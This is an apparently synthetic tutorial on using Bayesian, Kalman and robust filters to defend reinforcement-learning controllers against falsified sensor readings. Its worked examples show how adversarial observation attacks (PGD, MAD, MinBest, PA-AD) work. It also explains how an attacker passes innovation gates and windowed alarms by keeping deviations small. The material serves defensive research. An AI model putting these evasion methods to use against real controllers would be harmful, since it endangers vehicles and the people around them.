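# Bayesian, Kalman and particle filtering as a defence for learned controllers with manipulated sensors

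## What must a controller infer when its sensor readings may be false?

Bayesian filters estimate the state of a system from a series of imperfect measurements. A filter keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, predicts how the state will change, and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Engineers have used such filters for decades to cope with noisy instruments in aircraft, ships and robots. More recently, researchers have tried them as a defence for learned controllers, which are usually neural networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward). These networks can fail badly when someone alters their inputs very slightly, and a filter can check each input against all the earlier ones. How well the check works depends on what the filter's model assumes about how a reading can be wrong.

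### States, values and beliefs

For example, a vehicle drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. A sensor reports the distance to the obstacle ten times a second, and after each report the controller must either brake or hold the vehicle's speed. Braking slows the vehicle by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop.

If the controller knew the true distance, its problem would be a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states s (here the distance and the speed), a set of actions a, a transition model T(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step (say, a small penalty for stopping unnecessarily and a large one for crashing). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the controller doesn't need to remember earlier states. A policy π is a rule that maps the state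 to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected long-run reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions that the policy may choose there.

Real sensors err. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, get from the MDP to the more realistic problem by adding a set of possible observations and a function with the probability of each. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The added function is the observation model, Z(o|s): the probability of reading o when the true state is s. (Sutton and Barto also let it depend on the last action, which makes no difference for a distance sensor.)

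In a POMDP, one reading is rarely enough to act on, so the controller needs its whole history of readings and actions. It can compress that history into a belief state b, the probability distribution over possible true states given everything so far. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this approach to choosing actions from operations research into artificial intelligence. The controller needs the whole distribution because the single best guess can mislead. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 100 and a needless stop a penalty of 1. The controller should brake as soon as the probability that it must brake now passes about 1 per cent, even if the most likely distance is safe.

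If T and Z are right, the belief contains all the past information relevant to the next choice, and Bayes' rule updates it after every reading. However, Rodriguez, Parr and Koller noted that computing or even representing the full belief is intractable for large problems, so practical filters approximate it.

Most of these ideas are older than deep learning. Rudolf Kalman published his filter for linear systems in 1960. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, described the decision problem now called a POMDP. In 1993 Neil Gordon, David Salmond and Adrian Smith published the particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of sampled guesses. Attacks on neural policies came much later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, credit the first ones to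 three 2017 papers by Sandy Huang and colleagues, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues, and Jernej Kos and Dawn Song.

### Noise and attack

Random sensor noise follows a fixed observation model. If a distance sensor typically errs by 2 m in either direction, independently at each reading, averaging ten readings reduces the typical error to about 0.6 m, provided each reading is corrected for the distance the vehicle has travelled since. The errors cancel over time because they don't depend on what the controller is about to do.

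In an observation attack, an attacker falsifies the readings but leaves the world unchanged. Suppose the policy brakes at any reading of 30 m or less, and the attacker adds 6 m to every reading. The vehicle then starts to brake with at most 24 m left and hits the obstacle at 4 m/s or more. Averaging does not remove this error, because it is the same in every reading. The vehicle's motion does not reveal it either, since successive readings still fall by 2 m, exactly as T predicts. If a filter allows only for random noise, its estimate would converge on a distance that is 6 m too long, and its estimated uncertainty would shrink.

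If the attacker could have added only 3 m, the vehicle would have stopped in time. This limit is the attack budget ε, the largest distance allowed between the true and falsified readings at each step. When a reading has many components, such as the pixels of a camera image, experimenters usually measure the distance by the component that changes most, so an attacker with budget ε may shift every pixel by up to ε.

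*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual threat model. The attack happens at deployment, after training, when the policy is fixed. The attacker knows the policy, sees the true states, actions and rewards, and alters what the controller receives within ε at every step, but cannot change the world directly. Someone tampering with a real vehicle would often know less, but a designer who wants to know the worst case has reason to assume an attacker this capable.

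In the Atari game Pong, errors chosen by an attacker did far more damage than random errors of the same size. Sun and colleagues tested a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how good each action is and picks the action with the highest value, while changing each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network kept its perfect score of 21 under random noise of that size, but a trained attacker with the same limit reduced its score to −21, the lowest possible.

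### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this situation as a state-adversarial MDP. This is an ordinary MDP plus a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show when the true state is s. With a budget ε, B(s) contains every state within distance ε of s. The attacker is a function ν that picks a false state ŝ = ν(s) from B(s). The controller acts on ŝ, but the environment transitions from s.

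Fix the policy, and the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. From where the attacker stands, vehicle and controller together are simply the environment, and the "action" is the choice of ŝ. The probability of reaching s′ from s after showing ŝ is the sum over actions a of π(a|ŝ)·T(s′|s,a), which depends only on s and ŝ, as the Markov property demands. The attacker's reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. For false states outside B(s), Zhang and colleagues assign a penalty so heavy that no optimal attacker would ever incur it. Everything known about MDPs then carries over. A strongest attacker exists, it need not randomise, and the controller's value under attack satisfies

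V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess at V makes the values converge to the true worst case, because each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

For large problems nobody can run that calculation exactly, but an attacker can approximate it with the same reinforcement learning that produced the controller. In a 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues used this method to attack a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy scored 7,117 points undisturbed and 489 under the strongest earlier attack. The learned attacker made the runner go backwards and score −660. It needed no access to the network's internals, but it had to be able to run the policy many times.

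If the attacker is fixed instead and the controller adapts, the controller faces a POMDP whose observation model is the attacker's own rule, Z(ŝ|s) = ν(ŝ|s). This equivalence is exact, because drawing a false state from ν is the same operation as drawing an observation from Z. Memory therefore helps, as it does in POMDPs generally. For example, the attacker on the road might add 6 m only once the true distance is 36 m or less. As the vehicle passes 40, 38, 36, 34 and 32 m, the sensor then reports 40, 38, 42, 40 and 38. The reading 38 occurs at true distances of both 38 m and 32 m, and a rule that uses only the current reading cannot tell them apart. A controller can do so if it knows the attacker's rule and remembers that the reading jumped from 38 to 42 while the vehicle was moving closer.

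In a similar example from the 2021 paper, an agent crosses a small grid to a target while avoiding traps, and the attacker may report the agent's position as any of the four neighbouring cells. Without memory, the agent repeatedly ran into a trap. Its policy was a table computed exactly, so a faulty neural network could not have caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues then gave the fixed attacker's rule to a POMDP solver. The resulting controller had eight memory states and collected close to the full reward.

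The setting is a POMDP only while ν is fixed. An attacker who knows the policy will look for a new ν once the controller has adapted to the old one, and a belief computed with the old Z is then wrong. The 2020 paper says that a POMDP cannot describe the attack setting because it allows the attacker to respond, while the 2021 paper turns the setting into a POMDP by holding the attacker fixed. The attacker's ability to respond is also a reason to train the controller and attacker in turns, as the 2021 paper goes on to do.

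When the attacker does respond, there may be no best stationary policy (one that reacts only to the present reading and never changes). Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove this with a three-state example. The states form a ring, and in each the controller can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 point for moving from state 1 and 1 point for staying in state 2 or state 3. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning a point at every step is worth 100 in total. The attacker can make any state look like any other.

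| Policy | Value under the strongest attack, from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 (the best without an attacker) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin every time | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy that would earn 100 from every state without an attacker now earns nothing, because the attacker shows state 2 when the true state is 1 and state 1 otherwise. The attack doesn't affect the coin-tossing policy, which behaves the same whatever it reads. To be best from states 2 and 3, a policy must earn the full 100 there, so it must always stay. But the attacker can show state 1 there, so the policy must also always stay when it reads "state 1". It then earns 0 from state 1, where the coin-tossing policy earns 50. Therefore, no stationary policy is best from all three starting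 states.

More memory would not help the controller in this example, because the attacker can display state 1 forever, and the history then cannot distinguish one starting state from another. Memory helps only when the attacker's budget is tight enough, or the world's motion distinctive enough, that false readings still carry some information about the true state. So a designer first has to define "good under attack". It could mean the best average result over starting states or the best result from the worst starting state, and these can favour different policies.

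The coin-tosser also suggests a defence that involves no inference, which is to make the policy react less to its input. Zhang and colleagues prove that the value lost to the strongest attacker is at most a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that any allowed falsification can cause. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 19,802. No policy in such a problem can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities shift by less than about half a percentage point. Penalising such shifts during training works better in practice than the bound would suggest, but too strong a penalty would impair control, because a vehicle that hardly reacts to its distance sensor brakes badly.

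### The standard test attacks

Computing the strongest attacker is expensive, so most experiments use one or more ready-made attacks. Four names recur:

- PGD (projected gradient descent) changes the reading in several small steps, each in the direction that most increases the attacker's objective, and pulls the result back within ε after every step.
- MAD (maximal action difference, which Sun and colleagues call MaxDiff) looks for the reading within ε at which the policy's action probabilities differ most from those at the true state.
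- MinBest, which goes back to Huang and colleagues in 2017, looks for the reading within ε at which the policy is least likely to choose its best action.
- PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director), from Sun and colleagues, trains one component by reinforcement learning to decide which way to push the policy's choice, while a second one finds the reading within ε that pushes it furthest that way.

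MAD, MinBest and the usual PGD attacks treat each step on its own. Sun and colleagues prove that the step-by-step rules they examine can miss the strongest attack. To illustrate their argument against MinBest with invented numbers, suppose a controller can take a safe exit worth 4 or go on to a second choice between 10 and 0, where it picks the 10 with probability 0.6. Going on is worth 6, so it is the better action, and MinBest pushes the controller towards the exit. But if the attacker can lower that probability to 0.3 at the second choice, going on is worth only 3. The attacker then does more harm by encouraging the controller to go on and lowering the probability afterwards.

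The gap can be wide in practice. Sun and colleagues tested a policy for Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, that earlier researchers had trained with the penalty on shifting action probabilities. The policy earned 4,292 points undisturbed and 4,662 under MAD, so MAD did not lower its score. PA-AD, with the same budget, reduced the score to −1,296.

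## How does Bayes' rule update a belief, and when does it discount a reading?

### Predict, then correct

Suppose the controller holds belief b, takes action a and receives reading o. It first predicts where the action may have led, using the transition model:

b⁻(s′) = Σₛ T(s′|s,a) b(s).

The minus sign marks a belief that doesn't yet include the new reading. The controller then multiplies each predicted probability by the likelihood of the reading in that state, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

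b′(s′) = Z(o|s′) b⁻(s′) / P(o|b,a), where P(o|b,a) = Σₓ Z(o|x) b⁻(x).

Kaelbling and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule, which gives P(s′|o,a,b) = P(o|s′,a,b) P(s′|a,b) / P(o|a,b). They assume that the reading depends only on the new state s′, so P(o|s′,a,b) is Z(o|s′). They also assume that the new state depends only on the previous state and the action, so P(s′|a,b) is the sum b⁻(s′). An attacker can break the first assumption, for example by choosing each false reading based on the earlier ones.

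Their example is a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The sensor reports only whether the agent is at the goal. When the agent tries to step east, it moves east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. The agent starts in one of the three other cells with equal probability and tries to step east. The predicted probabilities for the four cells are then 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. The sensor doesn't report the goal, so the correction sets the third probability to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1, which gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second step east, again with no goal signal, the belief is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

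If an attacker had suppressed the goal signal, the agent might be standing on the goal while its belief gave that cell probability zero. A single likelihood of zero reduces a state's probability to zero, however strong the earlier evidence for that state, and the state regains probability only if T leads back into it from another state.

### The belief as a state

The belief summarises the history and might lose useful information. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011; first published in 2000) states that a summary is sufficient for control if it gives the same probabilities for the present state and the next reading as the complete history does.

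The belief passes this test when T and Z are correct. If two different histories end in the same belief b, then for any next action a, each reading o has the same probability, P(o|b,a), under both. Once the reading arrives, the update formula gives the same new belief in both cases. The same argument applies to every later reading and every expected reward, so the controller gains nothing by treating the two histories differently.

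A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. The actions stay the same. The reward for action a is r(b,a) = Σₛ b(s)R(s,a), where R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward in state s, and the next belief is the one that reading o produces, with probability P(o|b,a). The best achievable value satisfies

V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b,a) + γ Σₒ P(o|b,a) V(b′ₒ) ],

where b′ₒ is the updated belief after reading o.

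Kaelbling and colleagues remark that the reward in this belief MDP looks strange, because the controller seems to earn it just for holding a favourable belief. The formula is legitimate because a belief computed from a correct model matches how often each state occurs. An attack that the model doesn't account for breaks that match, so the computed reward can rise while the vehicle heads for a crash.

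Hauskrecht also notes that a belief over present states is not sufficient when readings or actions take effect after a delay. An attacker with a memory causes a similar problem, because the next false reading depends on something besides the vehicle's present state. If the attacker's rule is fixed and known, the designer can add the attacker's memory to the state and run the same update on the larger set of states, but the designer rarely knows the rule.

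### What normalisation removes

The denominator P(o|b,a) is the model's predicted probability of the reading. A tiny value means the reading was very surprising. But the denominator is the same for every state, so it doesn't change the states' relative probabilities.

Reduce the road example to two states, "obstacle" and "clear road", and assume for now that neither turns into the other. The sensor has ten possible outputs. After many unmanipulated readings, the belief is 0.99 for the obstacle and 0.01 for the clear road. The sensor then gives an output that should almost never occur in either state, with a likelihood of 10⁻⁹ if there is an obstacle and 10⁻⁶ if the road is clear. Multiplying each belief by its likelihood gives 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, and dividing by their sum lowers the belief in the obstacle to about 0.09.

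The filter reverses a well-supported belief here, even though almost anyone looking at that sensor would conclude that it had malfunctioned. The reading is a thousand times more likely on a clear road, and Bayes' rule uses only that ratio from the reading. An ordinary reading with likelihoods of 0.001 and 1 would have given the same belief, because any implausibility that the states share cancels.

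Bayes' rule gives the correct result for this model, in which every reading comes from Z. If that were true, a one-in-a-million event on a clear road would be the better explanation.

### Adding an attack component

The repair is to put the missing explanation into the model. Suppose that with probability ρ a reading has nothing to do with the true state and comes from some other distribution q. The likelihood becomes

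(1−ρ)Z(o|s) + ρq(o).

If ρ = 0.01 and a false reading is equally likely to be any of the ten outputs (q = 0.1), the added term ρq is 0.001 in both states. This is much larger than 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, so the two likelihoods are almost equal and the probability of an obstacle stays at about 0.99. In general, the filter discounts a reading when ρq(o) is much larger than (1−ρ)Z(o|s) for every state s that still has non-negligible probability.

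Statisticians have long used this construction for faulty data and call it Huber contamination. *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) traces a version for filtering to a 1994 paper by Schick and Mitter. With several sensors, a designer can give each one its own probability of being sound, as *EMORF/S* (2023) does. *Robust Filtering* (2025) describes a related filter that discards a faulty sensor's measurements and keeps using the others.

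The repair works less well against a false reading that is common on a clear road. Suppose the attacker sends a reading with likelihood 0.8 on a clear road and 10⁻⁶ with an obstacle ahead. With the attack component, these likelihoods become about 0.793 and 0.001, and the probability of an obstacle falls from 0.99 to about 0.11. That is better than the 0.0001 that the original model would give, but the odds are still eight to one that the road is clear. The attack component limits how far one reading can shift the odds, but the limit here is a factor of about 800, which is more than enough to overturn odds of 99 to 1.

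A second copy of the same reading lowers the probability of an obstacle to about 0.0002. The formula treats falsifications as independent, each with probability 0.01, so two in a row have probability 0.0001. Real attacks tend to persist. A designer can allow for this by making "the sensor is under attack" a hidden part of the state that carries over from step to step. With the same numbers and an attack that never stops, the probability of an obstacle after the second reading is still low, at about 0.015.

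Raising ρ makes the filter slower to accept honest readings that contradict its belief. If the example is reversed, the belief is 0.99 for a clear road when an honest reading of an obstacle arrives. That reading has a likelihood of 0.8 if there is an obstacle and 10⁻⁶ if the road is clear. The probability of an obstacle rises to 0.89 with ρ = 0.01, but only to 0.08 with ρ = 0.5, because the filter then attributes most surprising readings to an attack. The choice of q matters as much. If q had put 0.8 on the clear-road reading, on the grounds that an attacker who wants a crash would send it, the probability of an obstacle in the earlier example would still have been about 0.5 after one false reading.

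### Choosing an action from the belief

Acting optimally on a belief means solving the belief MDP, which has infinitely many states even when the road has only two. Hauskrecht reports that this problem is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon (at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory) and undecidable over an infinite horizon with discounted rewards. The exact solvers in that study could not handle a maze with 20 rooms, six actions and eight possible readings.

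Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, offered a much cheaper rule, known as QMDP. The designer first solves the problem as if the state were visible, which yields an action value Q(s,a) for each state. The controller then weights these values by its belief and picks

argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s)Q(s,a).

A network trained by reinforcement learning on true states can supply the Q-values, so the rule is a natural way to attach a filter to an existing policy.

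Say that continuing towards an obstacle has value −5, braking on a clear road has value −1, and the two correct choices have value 0. The readings above then lead to these decisions:

| Reading and model | Belief in obstacle | Value of continuing | Value of braking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible reading, no attack component | 0.09 | −0.45 | −0.91 | Continue |
| Implausible reading, with attack component | 0.99 | −4.95 | −0.01 | Brake |
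| Clear-road reading, with attack component | 0.11 | −0.56 | −0.89 | Continue |

The same reading and the same Q-values give opposite actions in the first two rows, and only the observation model differs.

The controller brakes whenever the obstacle's probability exceeds 1/6. With the earlier crash penalty of 100, the threshold would be about 0.01 and the controller would brake in all three rows. A large crash penalty therefore provides some protection by itself, but not much against repeated clear-road readings. A second one lowers the belief to 0.0002, which is below even that threshold. With the persistent-attack model, the belief falls only to 0.015, and the controller would still brake.

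QMDP misvalues actions whose benefit is information. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and knowing the true state from then on, so QMDP assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step and overestimates what the controller can achieve.

Suppose the obstacle's probability is 0.3, and the controller has two more actions that keep the vehicle at a safe distance for one step. Waiting carries a penalty of 0.05 and reveals nothing, while checking a second, reliable sensor carries a penalty of 0.1 and reveals whether the obstacle is there. Continuing is worth −1.5 and braking −0.7, so either new action looks better. QMDP values both new actions as if the true state will be known at the next step, so it picks waiting, which has the smaller penalty. One step later the belief is still 0.3, and QMDP picks waiting again. A controller that solved the belief MDP would check the sensor once.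 Hauskrecht points out in a footnote that it is slightly too strong to say that QMDP never chooses to gather information. If waiting were not available in this example, QMDP would check the sensor, but only because checking delays the decision at a small penalty. Failing to account for the value of information is a serious weakness in a controller under attack, because consulting a sensor that the attacker doesn't control may be the most useful thing it can do.

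Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, measure the possible loss by comparing two averages for a given belief: the value if the controller could choose the best action separately in each state, and the value of the best single action for all states. In the two-action road example, this gap is largest at a belief of 1/6, where it is 0.83. If Ξ is the largest gap over all beliefs, the QMDP value differs from the true optimum by at most γΞ/(1−γ).

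Planning d steps ahead in the belief MDP before applying QMDP multiplies that bound by γᵈ. Tan and Xu tested this on a version of the Tiger problem, in which an agent listens at two doors to find out which hides a tiger. With γ = 0.8, the error fell from 0.314 with no lookahead to 0.022 with twelve steps. But the search tree grows exponentially with d, and their experiments with neural policies used no belief lookahead.

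### How long an error lasts

A filter's belief can be wrong because its starting probabilities were wrong, which introduces an error once, or because T or Z is wrong, which introduces an error at every update.

*Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) gives an exact way to add up the second kind of error. It compares a filter that uses the right model with one that uses an estimated model, where both start from the same belief and receive the same readings. For each past step, the derivation updates the second filter's belief once with each model, then carries both results forward to the present with the right model. The differences between these pairs of results sum to the total error. If each update adds an error of at most e, and each step forward multiplies it by at most c, where c is less than 1, the total can't exceed e + ce + c²e + …, which is e/(1−c). With e = 0.01 and c = 0.9,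 the error stays below 0.1 however long the filter runs. Without any shrinkage, the bound reaches 1 after a hundred steps and is too loose to be useful. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) found the predicted pattern in simulation. The error was larger when the model was more wrong or forgetting was weaker, but it did not grow in proportion to time.

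This shrinkage is called filter stability, and one source of it is randomness in the world. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (2013, originally 1998) measure the error by relative entropy, Σₛ b(s) ln(b(s)/b̂(s)), where b is the right belief and b̂ the wrong one. They prove that each prediction step multiplies this error by at most 1−m, where m is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states. If an obstacle remains from one step to the next with probability 0.95, and one appears on a clear road with probability 0.05, the overlap is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. Each prediction then removes at least a tenth of the error. For a vehicle that moves exactly 2 metres closer at each step, m is zero. Prediction leaves the error unchanged, so only the readings can correct a wrong starting distance.

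Informative readings override the starting belief, and *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) proves that they bring different starting beliefs together on average. Very noisy readings can also help, because they barely change the belief and so don't undo the forgetting that the dynamics have already caused.

Boyen and Koller show that the correction step doesn't increase the error on average when the readings follow the model's probabilities, but a particular reading can increase it greatly. If the right belief in a clear road is 0.001 and the filter's belief is 0.01, the thousand-to-one reading from the obstacle example raises them to 0.50 and 0.91, and the relative entropy between them grows about eighty-fold. Such readings are so rare under the model that they hardly affect the average, but an attacker can send one whenever it would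 do the most damage.

Stricter conditions rule this out. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) defines a filter as stable if any two beliefs move closer together after every possible reading, including readings an attacker has picked. Tan and Xu guarantee a rate by assuming that every state has some minimum chance of leading to the same next states, and that all likelihoods lie between two positive limits. The guarantee can be weak. In their Tiger problem, it ensures only that the initial error shrinks by about 0.9 per cent per step, which halves it in 78 steps. An attack component helps meet the second assumption because it keeps every likelihood at or above ρq(o), which also prevents a single reading from eliminating a state.

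Even the strict version guarantees only that two filters with the same model and the same readings will eventually agree. If the readings are false, they will agree on a false belief. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) uses stability to limit the effect of a wrong starting belief, but needs a separate bound for a wrong model. An undeclared attack is a model error because it makes Z wrong at every step, often by so much that e/(1−c) exceeds the largest possible error.

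Forgetting also discards genuine evidence. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) uses stability to justify a controller that keeps only its most recent readings, since the loss from dropping older ones shrinks exponentially with the length of the window. That loss is acceptable when the readings follow the model. But if an attacker falsifies ten readings in a row, a controller that keeps only the last ten has no genuine evidence left.

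## How does a Kalman filter weigh a measurement?

The exact belief update sums over every state, which is impossible when the state is a distance or speed that can take any value. The Kalman filter avoids this sum by assuming linear motion and Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. The belief then stays Gaussian, so a mean and a covariance matrix describe it completely. The covariance matrix holds the variance (typical squared error) of each component and shows how errors in different components are correlated.

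### The model and its two steps

The model consists of two equations:

sₜ₊₁ = F sₜ + G aₜ + wₜ

oₜ = H sₜ + vₜ

In the transition model T, the next state is a linear function of the present state s, multiplied by a matrix F, and the action, plus process noise w with covariance Σw. In the observation model Z, the measurement is the state multiplied by a matrix H, plus measurement noise v with covariance Σv. Both noises average zero and are independent from step to step. For the vehicle on the road, s contains the distance and the speed, F subtracts the distance travelled between readings, and H selects the distance.

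Let the belief have mean m and covariance P. The prediction step moves the mean and widens the belief:

m⁻ = F m + G a

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Σw

The correction step then brings in the measurement:

z = o − H m⁻

S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + Σv

K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹

m = m⁻ + K z

P = (I − K H) P⁻

Here z is the innovation, the difference between the measurement and the filter's prediction of it. S is the covariance the model predicts for z, and K is the gain, which turns an innovation into a change in the estimate.

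These formulas are Bayes' rule applied to Gaussians. In one dimension with H = 1, the logarithm of the new belief is, up to a constant, −(s − m⁻)²/(2P⁻) − (o − s)²/(2Σv). The sum of two quadratics is quadratic, so the new belief is also Gaussian. Its peak is at m⁻ + K(o − m⁻) with K = P⁻/(P⁻ + Σv). The estimate therefore moves further towards the measurement when the prediction is less certain relative to the sensor.

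### The gain ignores the measurement

The formulas for K and P do not contain the measurement o, so a designer can compute the covariances before the first measurement arrives, as Yang and Boyd (2025) note in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering*. If the model doesn't change over time, the covariances normally settle at constant values.

For a scalar random walk with F = H = 1, no actions, Σw = 0.5 and Σv = 1, the predicted variance P⁻ settles at 1. The innovation variance S is then 1 + 1 = 2, the gain K is 1/2, and the variance after correction is 0.5. The next prediction adds 0.5 and returns the variance to 1.

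If a measurement arrives 10 units above the prediction, the estimate moves up by 5. Under the model, an innovation at least this large in either direction has a probability of about 1.5 in a trillion, but normalisation cancels this improbability, as it did in the obstacle example. The filter also reports a variance of 0.5, the same as after an unremarkable measurement. If later measurements are not manipulated, the error halves with each one.

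Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, prove that one bad measurement can have unlimited influence on a Kalman filter. They measure influence by the relative entropy between the filter's beliefs after the false measurement and after the original one. In the scalar example, the relative entropy is the squared shift of the estimate divided by 2P. Raising a measurement by 10 gives a relative entropy of 25, and raising it by 100 gives 2,500.

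A designer could lower the gain by assuming less process noise. With Σw = 0.01, the gain falls to about 0.095, so an innovation of 10 moves the estimate by about 0.95. But an innovation of 100 would still move it by about 9.5. The filter would also need about seven readings to halve the error after a real jump in the state.

### Rejecting surprising measurements

The usual fix is a gate, which rejects a measurement when z²/S is too large, using the S that the filter has already computed. If the model is right, z²/S follows a chi-squared distribution (the distribution of a squared standard Gaussian variable) and exceeds 6.63 only 1 per cent of the time. The innovation of 10 gives 100/2 = 50, so a 99 per cent gate rejects it and the filter keeps its prediction. In this example the gate accepts innovations up to 3.64, so a single accepted measurement can move the estimate by at most 1.82.

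The same statistic can serve as an alarm. *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack* (Gupta, Sikdar and Chattopadhyay, 2020) describes the common version, which adds up the scaled squared innovations over a window of recent steps. For ten scalar measurements, the 99 per cent threshold is 23.2. Ten innovations of 2.24 would each score 2.5 and pass the single-measurement gate, but their scores add up to 25, which raises the alarm. An attacker can still pass both tests by keeping the innovations small enough.

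The gate rejects 1 per cent of genuine readings even when nothing unusual happens, which does little harm. Rejecting them does much more harm when the state really has changed suddenly. Suppose the scalar state is the gap in metres to the car ahead, measured ten times a second, and another car cuts in and shortens the gap by 10 m. The gate rejects the first genuine reading of the new gap. The filter's predicted variance then grows by 0.5 at each step, since no measurement reduces it, and the gate slowly widens. Ignoring random noise, the gate rejects 27 readings and accepts the 28th, 2.7 seconds after the first. A vehicle at 20 metres per second travels 54 m in that time. The gain has meanwhile risen to 0.94, so the estimate jumps by 9.4 m when the reading is accepted.

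If the 10 m change is false and an attacker repeats it, the filter behaves the same way. The gate delays the false reading and then accepts it with almost twice the usual gain.

A gate that never widens would avoid this, but after a genuine jump the prediction stays wrong, so the filter could go on rejecting correct readings indefinitely. One filter that Duran-Martin and colleagues tested has this kind of gate, because it scales the innovation by the fixed Σv instead of S. In a simulation with occasional gross measurement errors, the filter's errors had a heavy tail, which occasional long runs of rejected readings would produce.

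### Limiting a measurement's influence

Some methods keep every measurement but reduce the influence of surprising ones. A Huberised Kalman filter replaces the squared penalty on the mismatch between state and measurement with one that grows only linearly once the mismatch passes a threshold. Past that threshold, a measurement's influence on the estimate stays constant however large the mismatch becomes.

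Other filters assume that measurement noise follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles a Gaussian near its centre but has much heavier tails. *Robust Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing Using Student's t Distribution* (Roth, Ardeshiri and colleagues, 2017) gives the probability of a value more than 3 units from the centre as 0.0027 under a Gaussian and 0.044 under a similar-looking t distribution. Noise is therefore a more plausible explanation for a measurement far from the filter's prediction, and the measurement's influence on the estimate declines towards zero as that distance grows.

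Duran-Martin and colleagues reach a similar result by changing Bayes' rule. Their weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF) multiplies the log-likelihood of each measurement by a weight W² between 0 and 1, which has the same effect as dividing Σv by W². One choice is W² = 1/(1 + z²/c²), where c sets how quickly the weight falls as z grows. This version takes about as much computation as an ordinary Kalman filter. It also keeps the variance suitably high when it gives a measurement little weight. With c = 2 in the scalar example, the variance after an innovation of 10 is 0.96 instead of 0.5.

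The table shows how far each method moves the estimate in the scalar example, with a predicted variance of 1. The settings are illustrative, and different ones could change the order of the methods.

| Filter | Innovation of 2 | Innovation of 10 | Innovation of 100 | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | 1 | 5 | 50 | Unlimited |
| Kalman with 99% gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Huber, threshold 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
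| Student-t measurement noise, 3 degrees of freedom (most probable state) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| WoLF, c = 2 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

For the last two filters, a measurement does the most damage when its innovation is moderate, between 2.8 and 2.9. WoLF limits the damage partly by making less use of ordinary measurements, as the first column shows.

The last column shows the effect of one measurement, but the effects of repeated false measurements add up. If every reading is 10 too high, the Huber filter's estimate is shifted by a total of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 after each of the first five readings.

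Using a t distribution doesn't guarantee a bounded shift either. Roth and colleagues obtain a fast filter by treating the state and the measurement as jointly t-distributed. The estimate then moves exactly as in the Gaussian case, but the reported uncertainty grows when the innovation is surprisingly large. With 3 degrees of freedom, an innovation of 10 still moves the estimate by 5, and it multiplies the reported spread by 13.25. Ignoring the rescaling that this filter does between steps, the next gain is 0.88 instead of 0.5. A correct second reading would therefore remove most of the error, while a false one would move the estimate nearly all the way to the false value. The joint distribution has this effect because one hidden scale factor governs both the prediction error and the measurement noise. A large innovation suggests that both were large, so the filter can't tell which one caused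 it.

A single surprising measurement doesn't show whether the sensor is wrong or the state has changed suddenly, so the interpretation depends on the model's noise assumptions. *Robust and Trend-following Kalman Smoothers using Student's t* (2010) offers two estimators. One assumes heavy-tailed measurement noise and resists outliers, while the other assumes heavy-tailed process noise and follows sudden changes. In the scalar example, an innovation of 10 moves the estimate by 0.4 if the measurement has the heavy tail and by 9.6 if the prediction has it.

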